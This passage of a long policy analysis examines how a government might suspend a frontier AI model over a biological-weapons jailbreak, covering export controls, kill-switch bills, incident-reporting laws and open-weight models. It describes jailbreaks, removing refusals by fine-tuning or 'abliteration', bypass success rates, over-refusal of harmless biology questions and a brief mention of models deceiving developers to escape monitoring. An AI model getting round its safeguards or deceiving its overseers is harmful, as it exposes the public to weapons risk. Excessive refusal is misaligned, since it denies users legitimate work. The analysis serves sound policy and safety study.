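A rule against serious bypasses mostly addresses the same danger, since keeping a model offline because it recited a textbook paragraph does nothing to prevent a million deaths. But testers can misjudge which bypasses are minor. CAISI's staff, for example, at first dismissed the ChatGPT Agent flaws that they later built into a working attack.

A bright line might also make lobbying less effective. The talk of an "attitude fix" in June suggests that good relations with officials can help a company get its model back. If officials had no discretion, companies would gain less by pleasing them. Lobbyists would probably dispute the definitions instead, arguing that an answer was never on the forbidden list or that blocking 99% of attempts closes a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such dispute, over Pliny the Liberator's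 screenshots. But definitions are easier to debate in public than attitude, so a bright line would still be some improvement.

Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable anywhere else, so it is badly placed to complain about a demanding test. However, the statement describes what the model can do, and working safeguards withhold some of that from users. It is a good reason to set a high pass mark, but not to choose the strict rule over a limit on serious bypasses or estimated risk.

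The financial argument is that a suspended model earns nothing, so its developer will pay for safety work to restore access. Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made wider access to its Mythos-class models conditional on sufficient safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled its staff working on cybersecurity safeguards. After the suspension, it opened a channel through which anyone could report cybersecurity jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement, but it kept its CBRN programme closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risks does.

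A developer that is losing money every day will choose whatever ends the suspension fastest. That may be a better safeguard, or it may be a crude block on all requests similar to the reported bypass. The pressure depends on the company's finances. A large developer with several models can wait for one to return, while a start-up with a single model might go bankrupt during a suspension over a minor finding.

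### Arguments against it

A model under the strict rule might spend most of its time offline. Suppose people find a new bypass after an average of seven days online, and each repair, including the government's check, takes 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June. The model would be online for seven days in every 26, or 27% of the time. If each repair and check together took one day, the share would rise to 88%. If only serious bypasses counted, and people found one a year, the model would be online 95% of the time even with 19-day repairs.

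Supporters of the rule can reply that developers would learn to work faster, and Sangfor's repairs within a day suggest that they could. But the government would have to work just as fast, and for biology it would need experts who are already scarce.

The word "known" is another weakness because developers benefit from not looking for bypasses. If one company pays for 10,000 hours of attacks and finds 30 bypasses, while another pays for 100 hours and finds one, the second company will probably be allowed to restore public access sooner, even if its model is less safe. A regulator could solve much of this by having outside testers spend the same number of hours on every company's model and by not penalizing developers for bypasses they report themselves. Developers could still choose not to search more than the rule required.

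Trivial findings could also halt a model that many people use, as the Amazon report arguably did in June. But nobody can be sure a finding is trivial until experts have examined it, and for a CBRN finding it seems reasonable to keep a model offline for the few days this might take. It is much harder to justify keeping it offline after they have decided the answer was harmless.

A company could try to harm a rival by quietly collecting bypasses of the rival's model and reporting one in the week of a launch. Amazon has its own AI models, but there is no evidence that it meant to harm a competitor in June. A real bypass is dangerous whoever reports it, and a hostile company may search harder than a friendly tester. A regulator could discourage abuse by trying each reported technique on all the leading models. Some techniques work on several companies' models, so a company that reported one might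 get its own model suspended too.

Finally, defenders and scientists would lose access to useful tools. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many drugs, nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic says is typical. A laboratory that lost such a model would work more slowly, and some users would switch to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The government could reduce the damage by letting vetted laboratories keep access, but this would not help a small hospital that had never applied.

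The strict rule makes sense for the first few days after a CBRN finding, when nobody knows how bad it is. It is too blunt as a condition for restoring public access, because it would keep a model offline over a leaked textbook paragraph just as it would over a universal jailbreak. A better order would specify how to search for bypasses, have independent experts grade the results, and let the model return once no serious bypass remained. Risk estimates could help the experts decide which bypasses are serious, but the inputs are too uncertain for the experts to rely on the estimates alone.

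### Restoring access in stages

A regulator could restore partial access by disabling CBRN subjects, much as Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. A classifier would have to recognise those subjects, and testers would need to attack that classifier before the model returned. The order would also have to specify whether a weaker model may answer the blocked questions. Many of the people whose questions were blocked, such as medical staff, would have nothing to do with weapons.

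Another option is to restore access to vetted users first, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. Developers already release some of their most dangerous capabilities this way. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with advanced cyber capabilities only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Vetted access keeps important work going, but it is a poor test of whether the public version is ready. Approved scientists have little reason to attack the safeguards, so a month without incidents among them would be almost no evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against the public.

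A temporary restriction can also last a long time. In September, more than two months after the government lifted the export controls, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on access for partners abroad.

The regulator could instead admit everyone but cap the number of biology questions each account can ask per day. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the imaginary developer's experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three dangerous answers a day. A cap would have to be lower than that to slow an attacker down, and a student would use it up in minutes. Identity checks are more promising because they make bans harder to evade.

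Access could return in stages, each with its own requirements. Vetted laboratories could regain access once the regulator had checked their security. The public could use the model with CBRN subjects blocked once testers had failed to get past the block in a set number of hours. Public access to those subjects could return once no serious bypass remained. The order would need a deadline for each decision. Without one, a developer earning most of its usual revenue with biology blocked would have little reason to finish the repair, and officials would have little reason to approve it because they might be blamed for the next bypass.

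## Legal powers to suspend a model and duties to report

The US government had no law written for dangerous jailbreaks when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. It used export controls, after learning of the bypass almost by accident. A lasting mandate would need a clearer power to take a model offline and a duty on developers to report the jailbreaks they find. Several laws and bills now contain parts of each, but most of the reporting duties apply only after someone has been hurt.

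### Export controls

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and the letter takes effect at once. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

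The law firm Mayer Brown lists two legal grounds for the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

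It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's authority is plausible but depends on what the government is trying to control. A model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needs to fix the problem.

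The government could instead treat individual answers as exports. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, and a detailed enough answer might qualify. This theory may work better for weapons than for hacking, because the Commerce Department already controls certain pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors, along with technology for making them. But Just Security says the rules were designed for discrete transfers, and a chatbot answers questions continuously. The June letter also named two models but did not specify any kind of answer.

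That leaves access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, since a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code. The export-control bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the bureau lacked this power.

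Commerce could point out in reply that foreign laboratories do copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules still do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the directive.

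Even if the courts upheld it, export control would be a poor tool against jailbreaks, because a bypass works equally well for Americans and foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the letter by keeping Fable 5 running for Americans with the bypass still open. If the bypass gave access to biological weapons information, domestic terrorists could still have used it. An export licence also sets no standard for safeguards, so the developer has no definite repair to make.

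### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

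The order does not authorise a suspension, and it expressly bars interpreting this part as permission for mandatory licensing. It is also unsuited to a CBRN mandate because the benchmark measures hacking ability, and would not identify a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking.

Thirty days is long enough to find some bypasses, since UK AISI needed only hours or days with Fable 5, but many others will appear after release, when the review is over. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if agencies define covered models too narrowly.

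Developers may find it harder to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests. S&P Global reported in July that when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The threat of another letter probably gives officials more influence than the order does, but it gives developers no clearer idea of what will satisfy those officials.

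### Bills that would let the government switch a model off

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to do all of these things.

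The bill covers commercial systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would update these definitions annually, taking CBRN capabilities into account.

The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, such as by ignoring a shutdown order. Press accounts disagree about these penalties. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), an article on the site of Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the bill, mentions only the maximum of $20 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum as $20 million per violation.

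A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Anthropic had no procedure this definite in June. But the bill sets no condition for turning a model back on, so the standard a model must meet would be as vague as it was then.

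The larger problem for a jailbreak mandate is that the secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Covered incidents are interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment by the model, loss of control, and unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), another article on his site, Lieu cited the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in support of the bill. Yet the Amazon finding would probably not have justified an order under the bill, because it came from researchers testing the model.

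The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would apply before deployment. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, including classified red-teaming, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department is a sensible choice for nuclear questions, since it already employs people with the right clearances. But the bill would not require a model to pass a test of jailbreak resistance before release.

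Neither bill is law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill, now H.R. 9917, as in committee. On 25 November, senators were still demanding action from Congress, and one called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year (Mills, 2026, *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. Days before the June letter, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported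 in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's proposals mostly cover what happens before release, so a mandate would still need rules for jailbreaks found afterwards.

### The senators' objections

On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent and four other senior officials to object to how the administration had handled Fable 5. They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but complained that nobody could predict when the government would restrict a model or what would satisfy it, and that customers and allies would therefore turn to Chinese models.

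Their evidence for that last point is mixed. They note that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension, but the rise may have had other causes. A more telling example is a company that OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July. It had to use a Chinese model to investigate because a US model refused requests. This is stronger evidence against excessive blocking than against sudden suspensions.

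The letter contains nine requests. In three of them, the senators asked how officials will distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, fixable vulnerabilities and capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk; how a company can submit technical evidence and appeal; and what legal authority lets officials informally demand changes to a model under threat of an export control. They wanted an unclassified response within 30 days.

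Kessler had already addressed some of this before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he assigned such assessments to CAISI. He described the executive order as the current framework and expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he doubted that more regulation meant more national security. The senators most needed to know the criteria for imposing or lifting a restriction, but his reported testimony included none.

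At the same hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also expressed doubts, asking whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks both a standard process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies. The lack of remedies is easier to fix, since an order could disable only a model's biology capabilities or require extra identity checks.

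### What developers must report

A power to suspend a model is of little use if officials don't know that anything is wrong. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents, and the Kill Switch bill would add a federal duty.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights or loss of control; some kinds of deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
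| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
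| AI Kill Switch bill | A covered incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | $2 million a day |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both acts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. Both also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller developers of frontier models must report too, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

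Neither act requires a developer to report a CBRN bypass that a researcher finds before anyone is harmed. Both acts include expert-level help with a weapon in their definition of a catastrophic risk, but an incident generally has to be reported only if that risk has caused harm. There is an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks, in which a user deceives the model.

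The acts may still affect how a company responds to a bypass. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that promised in its framework to report universal jailbreaks would have to do so. They also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept advertising its biology safeguards as unbroken after confirming a bypass could be in breach even though it had no incident to report.

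The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how. The code is voluntary, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, but CSET notes that EU regulators will assume that a developer following it complies with the act. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Article 73 of the act sets separate deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance.

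A researcher's bypass is not a serious incident under the EU definition either, because it has not led to any harm. But the code has another reporting requirement that the American laws lack. Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it has to update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of completing it. A universal bypass of the biology safeguards would surely require an update, unlike a narrow one that released textbook chemistry. This requirement is probably the closest any existing rule comes to making developers disclose a dangerous bypass before it causes harm, although the developer decides when the update is complete.

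According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Kill Switch bill excludes structured testing, which would rule out most researchers' findings. But its definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover someone who jailbreaks the public version of a model at home. Under the bill, loss of control includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, for example by disobeying the developer in a high-stakes setting. A lawyer could try to argue that this wording covers a jailbreak, but the drafters seem to have had in mind a model acting on its own, so a court might well reject that reading.

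Another federal proposal might apply to bypasses more directly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill under which private auditors, licensed by CAISI, would examine frontier developers. If an auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or pay $1 million per violation. A universal biological bypass sounds like a potential hazard, but developers would dispute whether narrower bypasses count unless the bill defined the term.

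### A biological bypass confirmed on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, a developer confirms an outside researcher's report that a short piece of text makes the developer's public model answer almost any question about biological weapons. The developer sells the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code. The table compares the developer's duties if nobody has been harmed with its duties if it also learns that day that an attacker used the bypass to kill 60 people.

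| Date | Nobody harmed | 60 people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 January | Nothing | Alert to a suitable authority under the California and New York acts, if more people are in imminent danger |
| Thursday 14 January | Nothing | Report to New York |
| Thursday 21 January | Nothing | Report to the EU AI Office |
| Tuesday 26 January | Nothing | Report to California, and to Homeland Security if the Kill Switch bill were law |
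| No fixed date | Updated risk report to the EU AI Office | The same |

If the bypass caused no harm, the developer could spend two weeks repairing the model without breaking any American reporting law. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but that promise is voluntary. The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter on Monday afternoon if someone told it about the bypass.

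The number of victims also affects who is entitled to a report of an attack. If the attacker had poisoned one person, only the EU would be. With 12 deaths and no other serious injuries, Homeland Security might be too, although the developer could dispute that its model's conduct caused the deaths. Neither case would meet the threshold in New York's and California's acts, which is more than 50 casualties.

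In a third and most worrying version, the developer learns from its logs that a customer used the bypass for three weeks and obtained detailed instructions for growing a pathogen, but there is no sign of an attack yet. The 24-hour rule generally would not apply, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and the definition generally requires that somebody has already been hurt. A responsible developer would call the FBI anyway, but it is odd that the two states have a fast deadline for imminent danger and a definition that leaves out an attack in preparation.

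### Designing a duty to report bypasses

Legislators could close this gap by making a confirmed bypass reportable in its own right if it unlocks dangerous CBRN answers on a model the public can use. This should apply whether a criminal, a customer or the company's own red team found it. New York's 72-hour deadline would be reasonable. It also runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone it by prolonging its investigation. Both states can accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, which would spare developers from filing three versions of the same report.

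Such a duty would have to exclude trivial bypasses, because automated tools can find hundreds of jailbreaks for a single model. If ten developers each reported 300 a month, and an expert needed two hours to assess each one, the regulator would need 6,000 hours of expert time a month, or about 40 full-time specialists. CAISI could hardly afford that on its present budget, and officials would probably read only the reports' titles. A severity scale could set the cutoff for reporting. Developers would log every bypass below it, and inspectors would sample the logs to check whether developers had rated bypasses as less severe than they were.

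Every report also creates another place the technique could leak from. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the Kill Switch bill would do the same for nonpublic information that developers submit. These exemptions keep journalists from obtaining a working bypass through a records request, but they don't protect against hackers or careless officials. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that a federal collection of sensitive model details under the June executive order would attract attackers. Both state acts also let officials forward reports to other agencies, which creates more copies.

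Most officials don't need to see the jailbreak technique itself. The California form calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain statement. An initial notice of a bypass could give the subject, how many kinds of question it gets the model to answer, whether anyone outside the company knows about it and whether it still works. The developer could keep the prompts and let a few cleared testers at CAISI run them on its premises. The public would get only totals. California is due to publish anonymised figures on incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, though very few incidents may meet the present definitions.

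Keeping a reported bypass permanently secret would prevent the regulator from warning other developers, whose models may be open to the same technique. If a bypass works on three companies' models and only one of them reports it, the regulator should warn the other two before anyone else works it out.

Researchers who find bypasses get much less legal protection than companies do. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. An employee could therefore report an unrepaired bypass even where the company had no duty to. That protection does not cover outside researchers, and New York's act has no whistleblower section. Someone who tests a model without permission may lose their account or be sued for breaking its terms of use.

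Members of the public can send incident reports to both states, but officials are required to review only those from developers. A state office might therefore also ignore a researcher whom a developer had ignored, as happened to Barton-Cooper. A workable law would protect people who report in good faith to a designated agency, let them do so despite non-disclosure agreements in bounty programmes, and require the agency to answer. It should not protect someone who posts the bypass online or keeps collecting weapons instructions long after proving that it works.

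Finally, a report has to reach an agency that can act on it, but the US agencies entitled to reports cannot suspend a model. California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes, can review a report and pass it on, but the act gives it no power to restrict a model. New York's new office can charge large developers for its running costs, which should help it hire specialists, though it too relies on disclosure and fines. The Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model offline in an afternoon. However, no law requires developers to tell it about a bypass, so it depends on tips.

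## Models that an order on one developer does not reach

Even if an order made Fable 5 refuse every dangerous question, a person could ask another model. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 high-risk or dual-use biology questions to 52 models, asking directly and without jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 379 of them. Adding five more models raised the number answered by at least one only to 388.

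A perfect safeguard on one hosted model would therefore withhold very few of these answers from someone willing to try other models. But Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model supplied what the question asked for, not whether the answer was correct, and a weaker model will be wrong more often. An order on Fable 5 would withhold only the help that Fable 5 can give and freely available models cannot, so its effect depends on how far behind those models are.

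### Removing refusals from a published model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer's classifiers, logs and account bans don't apply to that copy, or to a stolen copy of a hosted model. Whoever runs either kind of copy can remove its trained refusals with further training or by editing the weights directly, a method called "abliteration".

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on a pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports that less than $200 of further training cut one large open model's refusal rate to about 1%. Copies of open models with their refusals removed circulate on the same public sites as the originals. The pilot tested two such copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, and it is harder with larger models. A model with 2.8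 trillion parameters is also too large to run on a home computer, but a company in a permissive country could remove its refusals and rent it out to anybody.

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The developer of a published model can release a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete the copies people already have. Those copies may be easy to bypass even if the model refuses most direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this Chinese model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when a simple bypass was used. A developer can try to block such a bypass on its own service, but it would keep working permanently on downloaded copies.

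### How readily open models answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most cautious open-weight model that Marshall and colleagues tested, refused 47.1% of the questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious hosted model, refused 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of a separate set of harmless questions.

Other hosted models were much less strict. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the questions in its first test and 52.3% in July. Over the same period, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. An order on Anthropic alone would not cover these models either, but the government could at least order their developers to improve them.

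CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, four days after the order against Fable 5. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so a user who removed them could get more. Like Marshall and colleagues, CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy.

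The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from GLM-5.2 on dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The difference from BioTIER's 33.4% probably arises because BioTIER includes questions on the most dangerous subjects, which even permissive models sometimes refuse.

There is less evidence on the other classes of weapon. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Fifteen of the 27 gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what a web search would find.

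### How many months behind they are

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Other estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary with the method. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026, though this uses a generous definition of catching up, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a weekly blog post. *How far behind are open models* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. For hacking, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

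None of these figures is specific to biology. SaferAI's finding comes closest. It put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. The gap already looked small in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model that month on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Chinese open models did about as well. Four to ten months seems a fair guess for the gap in biology.

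The lag can be shorter for a particular skill if a developer trains for it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, and in August the company reported that the model outscored Fable 5, then two months old, on one hacking benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 still led on a second benchmark, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits.

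### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Researchers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards nobody can remove. The most encouraging result comes from filtering the training data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to reteach them the biology that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

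A well-funded team could train for longer than that, and the models were roughly 400 times smaller than a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. For specialised biological models, Wei et al. (2025) consider it unclear whether filtering can withstand retraining by a determined person.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts search the web more effectively than non-experts, so a filtered model might be bad at looking up virology. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on large models. One method of suppressing knowledge after training stopped models from using dangerous material they had retrieved, but it failed once researchers tampered with the weights.

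Defences that try to make a finished model resist retraining have done worse. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat them. Earlier claims of success are hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. A regulator could use a common test like this but would have no proven defence to require.

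### The displacement argument

If hosted American models become unreliable or refuse too much, users may move to Chinese open-weight models, which US officials cannot control. In the U.S. Senate letter of 3 August, the senators complained both about suspensions and about developers overcorrecting to avoid them. They asked the administration to assess whether its own actions could push users toward Chinese models, which they worry may expose users to censorship and espionage.

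Excessive refusals do push some people away. During OpenAI's breach in July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's model answered in under four minutes for five cents, and the expert who had written the question scored its answer at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one grader, but excessive refusals are more widespread. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of harmless biology questions in October and 57% in early November.

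There is much less evidence that a short suspension has the same effect. When Fable 5 went offline, its users could switch to OpenAI, Google or an older Claude model rather than a Chinese one. A hospital or foreign government that needs a model for years might more plausibly hedge against another suspension by choosing a model it can download, because it could keep its copy whatever the US government decides.

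The effect of a CBRN mandate depends on who switches to models it doesn't cover. A vaccine researcher who switches to DeepSeek costs an American company some revenue but doesn't make an attack more likely. An attacker who switches avoids the mandate and leaves no records with a developer who might have noticed a pattern and called the police. But driving harmless users away also gives more companies a reason to host permissive models, which makes those models easier for attackers to use.

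### What a delay is worth

The main reply is that the newest abilities usually appear first in hosted models. In April 2026, SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a test of practical virology, and it scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test. Until open models catch up, safeguards on the hosted model keep that ability from most attackers. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months gives people time to warn others and prepare. That argument is about AI systems that seize control, and the author finds misuse by humans more troubling, but preparation helps against both.

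A simple formula gives an idea of the size of the benefit. Suppose that a new hosted model without safeguards would lead to *r* extra successful attacks a year, beyond those that existing open models make possible. Its safeguards stop a share *s* of them, and open models match it after *m* months. Until then, the safeguards prevent

*A* = *r* × *s* × *m*/12

attacks. With an invented *r* of 0.5, or one extra attack every two years, the results are as follows.

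| Months until open models catch up | Attacks prevented if safeguards stop 90% | Attacks prevented if safeguards stop 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Even a perfect safeguard with a six-month lead prevents only 0.25 attacks on average, though that could still be worth a great deal if an attack might kill thousands. Raising a 90% safeguard to 100% prevents another 0.025 attacks, while keeping it at 90% and lengthening the lead by one month prevents about another 0.038. Once safeguards are fairly good, a government may therefore gain more by delaying the release of dangerous open models than by requiring one company to stop the last tenth of attacks.

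By the same numbers, a suspension that took the model offline for 19 days would prevent about 0.026 attacks if a universal jailbreak had completely disabled its safeguards, but only a tenth of that if they still stopped 90%.

The formula treats *m* as the delay every attacker faces. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the gap between release dates differs from the time a particular person needs to find a substitute. Someone whose project needs only what last year's open models can do isn't delayed. A novice who cannot run a huge model may have to wait months longer, until somebody offers a stripped version online.

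Patient attackers may also wait, in which case the safeguards only delay an attack. The delay then helps only if people use it, for example to stockpile treatments or improve the detection of outbreaks. But as long as developers protect every new hosted model and open models stay six months behind hosted ones, attackers who depend on open models will stay six months behind too.

### A rule covering every developer

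If every leading model reliably refused the same dangerous questions, an attacker would gain nothing by switching between them. Marshall and colleagues favour a shared minimum standard for this reason, but warn that uniform safeguards could all miss the same dangerous questions. They already found one shared gap. On one dangerous theme, which they do not name, most of the 52 models answered every question, and even the strictest Claude models answered most of them.

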